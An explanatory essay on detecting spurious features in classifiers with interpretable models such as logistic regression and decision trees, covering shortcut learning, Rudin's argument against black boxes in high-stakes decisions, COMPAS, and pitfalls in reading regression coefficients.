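# Using interpretable models such as logistic regression and decision trees to find spurious features in classifiers

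## Spurious features and models that can be read

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as emails into spam or not spam, or chest X-rays into pneumonia or no pneumonia. Developers usually build one by machine learning. They collect cases whose categories they know, and a training procedure searches for a rule that reproduces those categories. Sometimes the rule relies on an input that is correlated with the category in the collected cases but won't be in later ones. Researchers call such an input a spurious feature. One way to look for spurious features is to train a model simple enough for a person to read, such as a logistic regression or a small decision tree, and see which inputs it uses. How much this can establish depends on what "spurious" and "readable" mean, and neither word has a settled definition.

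### Classifiers and their scores

A classifier's inputs are called features, and the category it learns to predict is called the label. A feature can be a column in a table, the presence of a word or the brightness of a pixel. Developers normally split their labelled cases at random into a training set, which they use to train the classifier, and a test set, which they hold back to check it. Because the split is random, both sets contain the same kinds of case with the same quirks.

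The simplest score is accuracy, the share of test cases that the classifier gets right. Accuracy can be misleadingly high when one label is rare. If 50 of 1,000 emails are spam, a classifier that never flags anything has an accuracy of 95%. The F1 score leaves out the non-spam emails that a classifier correctly doesn't flag. Suppose a classifier flags 60 of the 1,000 emails, and 40 of those 60 are spam. Its accuracy is 97%, its precision (the share of flagged emails that are spam) is 40/60, and its recall (the share of spam that it flags) is 40/50. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, about 0.73.

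Many classifiers give each case a score instead of a yes or no. The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Including many obvious cases in the sample can inflate the AUC. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from fertility medicine, where a reported AUC was too high for this reason.

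Lipton (2016) points out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that standard scores like these require only predictions and true labels. They don't measure how the classifier reached its predictions. If the test set has the same quirk as the training set, a classifier that exploits the quirk scores better on all three.

### Core and spurious features

Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, give a compact formal definition. They split the input $z$ into two parts, $z_{\text{core}}$ and $z_{\text{spurious}}$, and compare the data in training with the data in deployment. With $y$ for the label and $\perp$ for statistical independence, the two parts must satisfy

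$$z_{\text{spurious}} \not\perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{ in training}, \qquad z_{\text{spurious}} \perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{ in deployment}.$$

So during training the spurious part carries information about the label that the core part lacks, and in deployment it carries none.

Suppose a classifier has to tell sports stories from business stories, in equal numbers, using two inputs. One is a source tag, a code the supplier left in the text. It predicts the right label for 99% of the training stories because one supplier delivered nearly all the sports stories. The other is a core cue, such as the vocabulary of the opening paragraph, which predicts the right label 80% of the time. Once the classifier is in use, stories come from many suppliers, and the tag's accuracy drops to 50%, the same as chance, while the cue's stays at 80%.

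If the tag and the cue make their mistakes independently, they disagree on 206 of 1,000 training stories, and the tag is right in 198 of those. A training procedure that minimises errors will therefore follow the tag whenever they disagree, and so ignore the cue. The resulting classifier scores 99% on a held-back test set and 50% in use. A classifier restricted to the cue would score 80% in both, so the classifier that does worse in use scores 19 points higher on the ordinary test. Its stated confidence is also wrong in use. When the tag and the cue conflict, the training data justify 96% confidence in the tag, but in use the tag is right in 20% of such conflicts.

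Tanaka and colleagues measured a real case of this. Their model predicts which of two optimisation algorithms will do better on a problem. The algorithms use only the order of the problem's values, but some of the model's inputs reflect their exact spacing. With all inputs, the model's R² (roughly, the share of the variation it accounts for) was 0.85 on ordinary test problems and 0.23 when the researchers stretched the spacing without changing the order. A model given only inputs that the stretching doesn't change had an R² of 0.45 on both the ordinary and the stretched problems.

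The second condition in the definition is too narrow if taken strictly. If the tag were right only 10% of the time in use, it would still carry information about the label, but the relation would be reversed, so the tag would do more harm than an uninformative one. A spurious feature is better defined as an input that helps predict the label in the training data but does not help, or does not help in the same way, where the classifier will be used. A core feature is an input whose relation to the label still holds where the classifier will be used. The difference between the training data and the data the classifier meets in use is a distribution shift.

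Shortcut learning is a classifier's reliance on spurious features. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) grouped many known failures under that name and added a toy experiment. The researchers trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but it did no better than guessing when the researchers moved the shapes, because it had learned to use position. The moons were also smaller, so a network that used shape or counted white pixels would have done just as well on the first test. That test therefore could not show which of the three rules the network had learned.

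Ordinary training does nothing to discourage a model from relying on spurious features. It minimises average error over the training cases, and Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* that this average takes no account of which attributes the model used. A model can learn a spurious feature even when another feature predicts the label better. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) treats as canonical the case where the core features determine the training label perfectly but are harder to learn than the spurious ones, which determine it only imperfectly. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a two-layer network trained on data where the true label depends on an exclusive-or (positive when exactly one of two conditions holds)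 and a spurious feature is simpler and linear. The spurious feature competes with the true one during training and eventually suppresses it, and it inevitably dominates when the spurious correlation is as strong as possible.

### Four hard cases

An accident of data collection looks like the easiest case for the definition. Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from three American hospitals. As Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, recount, the network had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place on the patient, in slightly different positions at different hospitals. The token gave away the hospital, and the hospital's pneumonia rate gave away the odds. On scans from new hospitals performance was surprisingly low, so there the token is plainly spurious. At the original hospitals it is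 not, as long as their pneumonia rates and habits stay the same. No radiologist would accept a diagnosis based on a token, so this is an uncomfortable result. But it does follow from the definition: nobody can say whether a feature is spurious without first saying where the classifier will be used. (A close relative is leakage, information in the training inputs that gives away the label and would not be available in real use, such as a billing code that a clerk enters after the diagnosis.)

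Other associations hold until someone acts on them. Lipton gives the example of credit scoring models, which use a borrower's debt ratio. Borrowers can improve this ratio by asking for a higher credit limit while spending the same amount, but that does not make them more likely to repay. As more borrowers do this, the ratio becomes less predictive. The pneumonia model rated asthma patients as low-risk because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. It would fail in a similar way if hospitals used it to decide who gets that treatment. Both examples fit the definition if "where the classifier will be used" includes the changes caused by using it. A test set of old records does not reflect those changes.

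The law can prohibit the use of a feature that isn't spurious. In 2011 every EU member state let insurers use sex as a risk factor in life insurance, according to guidelines from the European Commission (2011). That March the EU's Court of Justice struck down the exemption for sex-based premiums, with effect from 21 December 2012 (vLex summary). Sex was still a core feature for predicting life expectancy after that date, but insurers could no longer use it to set premiums. They could still use factors correlated with sex, as long as these were true risk factors in their own right, according to Mondaq's *Guidelines on the Practical Impact of the Test-Achats Judgment*.

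In April 2026 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, under which the Act no longer creates liability for neutral criteria that merely have unequal effects. A neutral criterion still breaks the law if it works as a proxy for a protected characteristic and the lender designed or applied it with the intention of favouring or harming people on that basis (wording quoted in NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*). The rule does not affect liability under the Fair Housing Act (Financial Services Perspectives, 2026). A postcode that stands in for race may therefore be open to challenge under one statute but not another, even though it predicts repayment equally well in both settings. An audit has to check whether an input is lawful separately from whether it is spurious.

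Writing style poses a different problem. Suppose the positive and negative examples in a text collection come from two groups of writers, one of which likes long sentences, hedges and semicolons. A classifier can use this difference, but it will mislead on text by anyone else, so the style is spurious. The style is spread over thousands of words, each slightly more common in one group, and the same words also carry the subject matter, so the inputs can't be split into a core part and a spurious part. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) avoids this problem by defining a feature as a property computed from the input. Such features are still hard to find by inspecting a model one input at a time. Images pose the same problem. Geirhos and colleagues mention high-frequency patterns, almost invisible to people, that networks can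 use.

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of a spurious feature, or shortcut. Li and colleagues list three lines of work, which they regard as complementary. These define a shortcut as a feature that fails under distribution shift, one whose link to the label is not causal, or one that tiny deliberate changes to the input can disrupt. Bell and Wang give an example where the first two definitions conflict. Tides and the brightness of the night both follow the moon, so brightness predicts tides without causing them. The relation is spurious by the causal definition, yet it is stable and useful. *Spawrious* (2023), which presents an image classification benchmark, calls a non-causal correlated feature spurious only if the classifier treats it as a feature of the class. Li and colleagues' own definition compares pairs of features by the errors associated with them. They prove that, under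 this definition, any classifier that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong has a shortcut feature if a core feature exists. That seems too broad to help an auditor decide which error to investigate.

Bell and Wang read 287 papers to see why researchers object to spurious correlations in practice. They found that 44% of the papers objected that a correlation does not generalise, 36% that it is irrelevant to the task, 28% that it does harm and 18% that a human would not use it. Some papers raised several objections, and only 4% relied on causation. Defining spurious features by what changes between training and use belongs with the largest group. This definition also has what Bell and Wang describe as that group's main weakness, which is that researchers rarely specify which new data the correlation should generalise to.

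### The models

Logistic regression gives each input a weight, or coefficient, adds up the weighted inputs and converts the sum into a probability $p$ of the positive label:

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + b_1 x_1 + \dots + b_k x_k .$$

The left side is the log-odds, and each coefficient is measured in that unit. In the example of the source tag, code each input as +1 when it points to sport and −1 when it points to business. The coefficients come out at about 4.6 for the tag and 1.4 for the cue, so a reader can see at once which of them decides a conflict. (Additive models are a more flexible relative: they replace each straight-line term with a curve.)

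A decision tree is a flowchart in which each branching point tests one input and each endpoint, called a leaf, gives a prediction. The usual training procedure is greedy. It picks the test that best separates the labels, splits the data on that test, and repeats the process on each part. On the same example, the tree needs only one test, of the tag. Adding a test of the cue below it would not change any prediction, so a tree pruned of tests that don't affect its predictions leaves the cue out.

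An ensemble combines the predictions of many models, usually hundreds of decision trees whose errors partly cancel. Random forests average the predictions of trees grown on random variations of the data, while boosting grows trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. A person can read one tree as a flowchart but can't read hundreds of them together.

A large ensemble is a black box. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses the term for a function that is either too complicated for any human to comprehend or kept secret by its owner. A secret formula may be simple enough to understand once published, but publishing a neural network's parameters does not make the network readable. An interpretable model has a form restricted in advance so that a person can read how inputs lead to predictions.

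A post-hoc explanation describes a black box using a separate method applied after training. One common kind is the surrogate model, an interpretable model trained to copy the black box's predictions instead of the true labels. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) write in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* that a post-hoc method approximates the model and may misstate how it reached a decision, whereas an interpretable model is its own exact explanation.

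### Three senses of "interpretable"

Lipton distinguishes three senses in which people call a model transparent. A model is simulatable if a person can work through every step from the inputs to the prediction in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive meaning. It is algorithmically transparent if people understand the training procedure, for example well enough to prove that it converges to a single solution.

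| Model | Simulate the whole | Understand each part | Understand the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree with five leaves | yes | yes | mostly |
| Tree with thousands of leaves | no, only single predictions | yes | mostly |
| Linear model, 50,000 word features | no | yes | yes |
| Linear model on embeddings | no | no | yes |

A five-leaf tree with readable inputs is short enough to read in full. In a balanced tree with 4,096 leaves, each prediction takes only twelve tests, so a person can still check a single suspicious case, but checking all the leaves for a bad rule is much harder. Lipton makes the general point that the size of a tree can grow much faster than the path through it. When Billa and colleagues compared sixteen interpretable methods, they kept ordinary trees simulatable by capping them at six tests in a row, which still allows 64 leaves. That is far more than the roughly seven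 items people can handle at once, according to an old estimate cited by Rudin.

The last column has "mostly" because greedy training is easy to follow step by step but doesn't guarantee the best tree. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) orders the senses of transparency so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. Greedy trees fit this ordering only if a clear training procedure counts as transparent without that guarantee.

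A linear model with 50,000 word features has one weight per word, so each weight has a meaning. An auditor can sort the weights and read the top few hundred, which works well for catching a source tag with a huge weight but poorly for catching a writing style made of 5,000 small weights. The last model in the table is also linear, but its inputs are embeddings, lists of several hundred numbers that a neural network computes from a text. No single number in an embedding has a meaning that anyone can state, so learning that input 212 has a large weight doesn't help the auditor. Lipton concludes that linear models are not inherently interpretable, and that a compact neural network could be more transparent than an unwieldy linear model or a deep tree.

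Decomposability matters most for finding spurious features, because the search consists of recognising an input that should not be in the model. Simulatability adds assurance that no other spurious features have been missed. Understanding the training procedure helps very little, because a provably unique solution can still depend entirely on a spurious tag.

### What an audit examines

If an auditor fits a logistic regression to the sports and business stories and finds a weight of 4.6 on the source tag, the tag and the label are associated in the data, even after allowing for the cue. Geirhos and colleagues call this a shortcut opportunity, which they distinguish from the decision rule that a particular model learns. If the finding is about the data, the remedy is to change the data by deleting the tag or collecting stories from more suppliers.

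Sometimes the logistic regression is itself the classifier that will be deployed. The weight then also shows that the deployed classifier will follow the tag whenever the tag and the cue conflict. The only further judgement needed is that the tag will stop predicting the label in deployment.

Often we want to find spurious features in a different classifier, such as a neural network trained on the same stories. The weight of 4.6 suggests that this network might use the tag too, but the network may have learned something else. Only a test on the network itself can settle this, such as an ablation that removes the tag and measures how the predictions or accuracy change.

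Training a surrogate on the network's predictions is not a reliable way around such a test, because a surrogate can match the predictions while using different inputs. Suppose the network relies only on the cue. Tag and cue agree on 79% of the training stories, so a surrogate given the tag but not the cue would copy the network fairly well and wrongly suggest that the network uses the tag. Rudin argues that this happened with COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's scores, found that the fit depended on race and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear and may not depend on race beyond race's correlation with age and criminal history.

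## The argument for interpretable models in high-stakes decisions

COMPAS is also a central example in Cynthia Rudin's argument against using black boxes for high-stakes decisions in courts, hospitals and banks. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, published the final version of her paper in 2019, when many researchers were inventing ways to explain black boxes. She thought they should be building models that need no separate explanation. Her paper is a long list of complaints, but they fit together as an argument with five premises:

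1. In high-stakes decisions, people must be able to find a model's errors and contest them.
2. A black box does not allow this.
3. Post-hoc explanations are not faithful enough to make up for it.
4. Interpretable models do allow it.
5. Interpretable models need not be less accurate.

She concludes that people making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of black boxes with explanations attached.

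If the first premise is an absolute requirement, the conclusion follows without the fifth, because a court would have to use a readable model however inaccurate it was. But the strictest rule Rudin proposes would forbid a black box only where an interpretable model performs equally well. So she treats the ability to find errors as a strong reason to be weighed against accuracy, which makes the accuracy premise the most important of the five. A readable model that is just as accurate for some task is the better choice even if it makes errors only slightly easier to find. If it is less accurate, someone has to show that people will catch enough of its errors to make up for the extra ones.

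Even if accurate interpretable models exist for most tasks, there may not be one for the task a hospital cares about. Rudin's rule allows for this because it applies case by case.

### COMPAS and its 130 inputs

American courts use COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) in bail and parole decisions. Experts designed its formula around surveys, without any standard machine learning method, and the owner keeps the formula secret. Each score requires more than 130 inputs, which people type in by hand.

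Suppose they get 1% of the entries wrong, and that each error is independent of the others. The chance that a form contains at least one error is

$$1 - 0.99^{130} \approx 0.73 .$$

If each entry on a form had a 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 inputs would contain an error, and the average form would contain 1.3. Only 3% of forms with three inputs would contain one. Rudin reports that a three-rule model using little more than age and past offences predicts arrests about as well as COMPAS does. She adds that typing errors have sometimes decided bail hearings. Such errors could, by chance, lead to different decisions for two people with identical histories, which some critics consider procedurally unfair in itself.

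The 1% is Rudin's assumption, and the calculation probably exaggerates the contrast. Errors may cluster on the forms of a few careless clerks, which would leave more forms clean. Many of the 130 entries may hardly affect the score, whereas a mistake in one of only three inputs is likely to matter. The calculation also doesn't depend on opacity, since a logistic regression with 130 published weights would have just as many typing errors. But with published weights, a defendant who spotted an error could recompute the score and show the judge how much difference it made, which a defendant scored by COMPAS can't do.

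The secrecy also makes the score hard to combine with other information. COMPAS does not take into account how serious the current crime is, so judges have to allow for that themselves. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know the score leaves it out. Even a judge who does know has to guess how far to adjust the score, because some of the secret inputs may be correlated with seriousness, in which case the score already partly reflects it. If the formula were a short list of factors and their points, the judge could see that seriousness was not on the list.

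COMPAS is a weaker example than it seems, because its opacity comes from secrecy. Rudin says that, judging by its documentation, it would be an interpretable model if its owner published it. (This is hard to reconcile with her complaint that it is overcomplicated, and a formula with 130 inputs is far too long to keep in mind at once.) Publishing the formula would solve both the judge's problem and the defendant's without a simpler model. COMPAS therefore supports disclosure more directly than it supports simplicity. Rudin connects the two by noting that outsiders can easily reverse-engineer a secret formula with few inputs, so a company that wants to keep its formula secret has a reason to make it complicated.

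### Is proven reliability enough?

The philosopher Alex John London thinks it is a mistake to insist on understanding medical models. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing how they work, because trials have shown that they are effective. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) relates this view to evidence-based medicine, which ranks randomised trials as the strongest evidence and expert opinion as the weakest. Evidence-based medicine gives little weight to knowledge of biological mechanisms, because it is only indirect evidence that a treatment works. London wants models held to the same standard, preferably through randomised trials that measure whether patients do better. Explaining a prediction in causal terms can mislead, since models learn associations.

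This is a good objection to the premise that people must be able to find a model's errors. A readable model can still fail to help patients, and only a trial would show whether it helps.

Grote replies that trial results transfer less well for models than for drugs. If a drug trial includes the relevant groups of patients, its results often hold elsewhere, although philosophers dispute how often. But a model's performance can change between hospitals in the same city. Grote cites a model for detecting diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists during development but couldn't grade many images taken in a Thai hospital because the lighting was poor.

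Spurious features strengthen this reply. The pneumonia network that relied on a metal token would have passed a trial run only at the original hospitals. A trial at a new hospital would have shown that performance dropped, but not why. London's standard therefore works best when the trial takes place where the model will be used and someone repeats it after the equipment or the patients change. Under those conditions, a trial is better than reading the model because it measures the harm directly.

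London's analogy also fits courts less well than hospitals. A clinical trial establishes an average benefit, but showing that a scoring system is right on average does not address the complaint of a defendant who wants a score corrected because of a typing error on the form.

Rudin and colleagues see little need for interpretability in advertising, where the stakes are low, or when a person can check the result afterwards, such as when software outlines the chambers of the heart on a scan. They want it for self-driving cars, even very reliable ones, because someone has to find out what went wrong after a crash.

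### Finding the cause of an error

During the California wildfires of 2018, Google displayed air quality predictions from the company BreezoMeter. The predictions described the air as good for outdoor activities while other models rated it dangerous and people were finding ash on their cars. Rudin says outsiders will never know how the model could have been so wrong, because it is proprietary.

People still found the error in BreezoMeter's model without reading the model, by comparing its output with other evidence. They couldn't find the cause, so they couldn't predict when the model would fail again, though the secrecy was no obstacle for BreezoMeter's own engineers.

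People with access to a black box can also investigate causes. Grote describes a team that built a deep learning model to predict acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. The researchers set the weights of individual inputs to zero to see how the predictions changed, and checked whether the model could also predict known markers of the disease. Grote thinks these checks are useful but, with so many inputs, can't guarantee stable performance. Each ablation, as zeroing an input is called, tests only one suspicion, which someone must already have. So the claim that black boxes don't let people find errors is too strong, but they do make errors slower to find, and people outside the company often can't look for them at all.

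### Wrong and incomplete explanations

Rudin argues that post-hoc explanations "must be wrong" because an explanation that matched the black box perfectly would be equivalent to it, and people could use the explanation instead. So whenever the black box is needed, the explanation must differ from it somewhere. If a surrogate agrees with the black box on 90% of cases, it misdescribes the other 10%, and a user can't tell whether a given case is among them.

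The 90% figure may overstate how often a surrogate's explanations are right, because it measures only how often its predictions match the black box's. If the surrogate relies on different inputs from the black box, as Rudin thinks ProPublica's model of COMPAS did, its explanations could be wrong for every defendant.

The proof applies to explanations that try to reproduce the whole model. A narrower explanation can be exactly true. For example, a lender might tell an applicant that its model would have approved the loan if the applicant had owed $1,000 less. The lender can verify this by running the model again with the lower debt. Rudin objects that such counterfactual explanations leave out too much. Another change, such as a better-paid job, might also have secured the loan and been easier for the applicant, and the explanation doesn't show how to allow for facts outside the database.

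Saliency maps, which are heat maps of the parts of an image that mattered to a network's prediction, are incomplete in a more serious way. Rudin shows two maps for the same photograph of a dog, one explaining the label "Siberian husky" and the other "transverse flute". The maps look almost identical. Someone who saw only the first would think the network's prediction was well founded.

Some maps may not depend on what the network has learned. Grote describes a test by Adebayo and colleagues, who compared maps from a trained network with maps from an untrained one with random weights. They also compared maps from networks trained on correct and on shuffled labels. The maps often barely changed, and a later study found the same problem with medical images. This is stronger evidence than Rudin's proof because it concerns methods that people use. Choosing a better method is difficult too. Garouani,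 Mothe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, discuss LIME, which explains a single prediction by fitting a small linear model around it, and a close variant, xLIME. They find no accepted way to measure which of the two is more useful for a given purpose.

But an explanation doesn't have to be right every time to help find spurious features. Rudin concedes this in passing when discussing the pneumonia network, which also picked up the word "portable" on some X-ray images. The word marks images taken with portable machines, which hospitals use for patients who are too ill to move, so it is related to how ill the patient is but shows nothing about the lungs. Rudin writes that with an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model", the problem would never have gone unnoticed. Grote agrees that saliency maps can catch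 glaring shortcuts, such as a Covid-19 model's reliance on text markers in the image.

Suppose a method reveals the network's reliance on the word in only 10% of the images that carry it. If its failures are independent, an auditor who looks at 50 of those images has a 99.5% chance of seeing the problem at least once ($1 - 0.9^{50}$). The auditor can then remove the word from the images and check whether the predictions change. False alarms take some time to check but do little other harm. A patient or defendant, however, has only one explanation of one decision and cannot average out the mistakes.

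This considerably weakens Rudin's third premise when the aim is to find spurious features, but not when it is to justify a decision to the person it affects. However, the calculation fails if the method consistently misses some kinds of spurious feature. A heat map can't separate two features in the same place, such as the texture and the shape of a tumour, and looking at more images won't help. Fifty explanations that show no spurious features are therefore poor evidence that a network has none.

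### What reading a model is for

Maya Krishnan, another philosopher, argues in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that interpretability is a poor goal. She says that the term has no clear meaning and that people who ask for it usually have another aim: to justify believing a prediction, prevent discrimination, or settle conflicts between the model and other evidence. Developers can often address those problems directly, for example by checking the training data or comparing error rates between groups. Once they have solved them, it is unclear what interpretability would add.

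Rudin can accept much of this. She also thinks that no single definition of interpretability works for every field. Rudin and colleagues claim that a readable model lets people decide whether to trust it, not that it deserves trust. Grote lists Krishnan among the pragmatists, who see opacity as a problem only when it interferes with some purpose. Finding spurious features is a specific purpose, so researchers can test whether reading a model works better than the alternatives.

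An advantage of reading a model's weights over the direct methods is that it can reveal an input nobody had thought to question. To compare error rates between hospitals, an auditor must already suspect that the hospital matters and must have data from several of them. A company can also read the weights before it releases the model, when it has no data yet from the place where the model will be used.

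The reader still has to recognise that the input doesn't belong. A metal token is obviously irrelevant to pneumonia, but an unexpected blood measurement is harder to judge. Grote notes that many diseases have no known biomarkers, so even experts may be unable to tell a spurious relation from a real one. Experiments with users also suggest that people overlook faults in quite simple models. The fourth premise is therefore safest if limited to the claim that interpretable models make their errors visible.

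Rudin's best evidence that people find data problems by reading interpretable models comes from a project on electrical grid failures in New York City. The data included free-text trouble tickets, new inspection reports and accounting records for cables going back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. Reading the models led to bigger gains because it exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data were generated. The team corrected these and retrained, and the most accurate models it found were sparse. This is one project, described by a participant, and no second team worked on the same data with black boxes. It does show how reading a model can help improve its accuracy, an effect that benchmarks on fixed data can't measure.

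### Accuracy and cost

Rudin limits her strongest claim about accuracy to structured data with meaningful inputs, such as age or number of arrests. She says simple and complex models often perform about equally well on such data, and suggests that this is because many different models usually fit a finite dataset almost equally well. The set of models whose error is close to the best is called the Rashomon set. If it is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model, but Rudin admits that finding that model can be a very hard computing problem.

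Images are a difficulty for this argument. Grote points out that the studies in which models matched medical experts at image diagnosis all used deep learning, and he doubts that a regression or a decision tree could replace those networks. Rudin proposes building interpretable parts into a network. One such network identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with typical heads, throats and feathers from its training images. It is roughly as accurate as the ordinary network it was based on.

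Grote prefers this approach to post-hoc explanation but finds the two hard to distinguish. He asks what difference it makes whether a heat map comes from a network's last layers or from a separate program placed on top. A user can see which feathers the network compared, but can't follow how it turned pixels into a measure of similarity. For images, the accuracy premise therefore holds only if "interpretable" has a looser meaning than it does for a short decision tree. An auditor might see that such a network relies on the wrong part of a picture and still miss its reliance on a spurious texture in the right part.

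If an interpretable model is less accurate than a black box, how much that matters depends on how many of each model's errors reviewers catch. Suppose the black box gets 1,000 of 10,000 cases wrong and the interpretable model gets 1,200 wrong. If reviewers catch none of the black box's errors, they need to catch more than 200 of the interpretable model's, about 17%, to end up with fewer uncaught errors. If post-hoc explanations help them catch 10% of the black box's errors, that threshold rises to 25%.

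These counts must come from where the model will be used. The source-tag classifier led by 19 points on the ordinary test, and anyone who took that lead as the performance lost by choosing an interpretable model would have chosen the wrong model.

Interpretable models also take money and labour to build, as Rudin concedes. Experts have to decide what would make a model readable in their field, the computation is usually harder, and many organisations have no analysts with the right training. Rudin and colleagues add that reading a model invariably turns up problems in the data, which delays the model's release. Rudin argues that in high-stakes decisions an analyst's time costs less than a flawed model. That is plausible for society as a whole, but the company selling the model pays the analyst, while somebody else suffers from the flaw, such as a prisoner who may serve extra years because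 of a mistake in a score.

Rudin thinks profit is the one obstacle to interpretable models that only policy can remove. Few customers would keep paying for each prediction from a three-rule model they could copy onto a card. Companies may also say that secrecy stops people from gaming a score. Rudin answers that a score people can game is probably badly designed, since with good inputs, people would raise their scores by actually improving. By that standard, the debt ratio in credit scoring is a bad input.

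Rudin's stricter proposal would forbid a black box when an equally good interpretable model exists, making companies answerable for selling unnecessary black boxes. She admits that this rule could drive companies out of useful work if lawmakers applied it too broadly, and she suggests paying developers a lump sum for models that they release to the public. Her weaker proposal would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. This seems the better place to start because it would produce evidence on whether interpretable models can match black boxes in accuracy where that evidence is most needed, especially if the reports included results from places that did not supply the training data.

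### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act does not require interpretable models. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 13*, providers must make a high-risk system "sufficiently transparent" for the organisations using it to interpret its output, and the instructions must cover the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable". A black box with a post-hoc explanation could meet that standard. As of December 2026, the requirement does not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under the safety laws in Annex I. Annex III includes employment, law enforcement and the administration of justice, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains, so the earlier date would apply to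 a European equivalent of COMPAS. The European Commission's *Article 86* separately gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk system's role in certain decisions that seriously affect them. This right has applied since 2 August 2026, but the rules for classifying systems as high-risk were postponed, so it is uncertain how far people can rely on it before December 2027. The article does not require explanations to be faithful to the model, an omission that Rudin had already criticised in the EU's data protection law.

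## What the coefficients of a logistic regression reveal and hide

Many audits start with a logistic regression because it seems easy to interpret. Each input has one coefficient, with a sign and a size. The coefficients describe the model exactly, but people often draw conclusions from them that they don't support.

### From log-odds to risk

The odds of an outcome with probability $p$ are $p/(1-p)$, and a logistic regression adds up its weighted inputs to get the logarithm of the odds. If input $x_j$ rises by one unit and the other inputs stay the same, the log-odds change by the coefficient $b_j$. The odds therefore change by the factor

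$$\frac{\text{odds after}}{\text{odds before}} = e^{b_j},$$

which statisticians call the odds ratio.

Suppose a model that predicts death from pneumonia has a coefficient of −0.5 for a condition that a patient either has or doesn't have. For a patient whose risk would be 11% without the condition, the odds of dying are 0.11/0.89, or about 0.124. The condition multiplies these odds by $e^{-0.5} \approx 0.61$, which gives odds of 0.075 and a risk of about 7%. The same coefficient would lower a risk of 50% to 38%, and a risk of 1% to 0.6%. An odds ratio of 0.61 therefore means that the risk falls by nearly 39% when it is small, but by only about a quarter when it is 50%.

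The size of a coefficient also depends on how the developer coded the input. In the sports and business example, the developer coded the source tag as +1 for sport and −1 for business, and its weight was 4.6. Switching the tag from business to sport therefore adds 9.2 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 9,800. If the developer had coded business as 0 instead, the coefficient would be 9.2 and every prediction would stay the same.

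### Reading the weights

The first step in comparing coefficients is to put them on a common scale, usually by multiplying each one by the standard deviation of its input. The scikit-learn tutorial *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models* shows why, using a linear model that predicts the wages of 534 American workers in 1985. The model is not a classifier, but its coefficients raise the same problems. Union membership has the largest raw coefficient, well ahead of age and experience. But membership can change by only one unit, while workers' ages differ by decades. After scaling, the coefficients for experience, age and education are the largest in magnitude.

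The units of a coefficient are easy to get wrong. The tutorial describes its coefficients in dollars per hour, but the model predicts the base-10 logarithm of the wage, so the coefficient of 0.055 for a year of education means about 13% more pay.

The auditor then ranks the weights by size and compares each sign with what people in the field would expect. In a model of pneumonia deaths, a positive weight on age is expected, but a negative weight on a lung disease needs an explanation, as does any large weight on the serial number of the X-ray machine. The source tag would also stand out, because a supplier's code has no bearing on whether a story is about sport.

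This procedure works well if each spurious feature is a single input with a large weight and if inputs with large weights are related to the label, but neither condition always holds.

### Copies of the same input

Developers usually train a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, so that the model doesn't fit chance patterns in a small sample too closely. Ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared weights, and the lasso penalises the sum of their absolute values.

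Suppose the sports and business data contain the source tag twice, once as a code and once as the supplier's name. The predictions depend only on the sum of the two weights, so the penalty alone determines how the model divides 4.6 between them. Putting all the weight on one copy gives a squared penalty of $4.6^2 \approx 21.2$, while an equal split gives $2 \times 2.3^2 \approx 10.6$. The absolute-value penalty is 4.6 in both cases. Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, prove for linear regression that ridge gives identical inputs identical weights, while the lasso has no unique solution. When inputs are highly correlated but not identical, the lasso tends to keep one and drop the others.

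With ten copies of the tag, ridge would give each a weight of about 0.46, and the core cue, at 1.4, would rank first. The classifier would still follow the tag whenever tag and cue conflict. *Genomic selection using regularized linear regression models* states that each of $k$ copies gets $1/k$ of the weight, but each gets slightly more because splitting the weight reduces the penalty.

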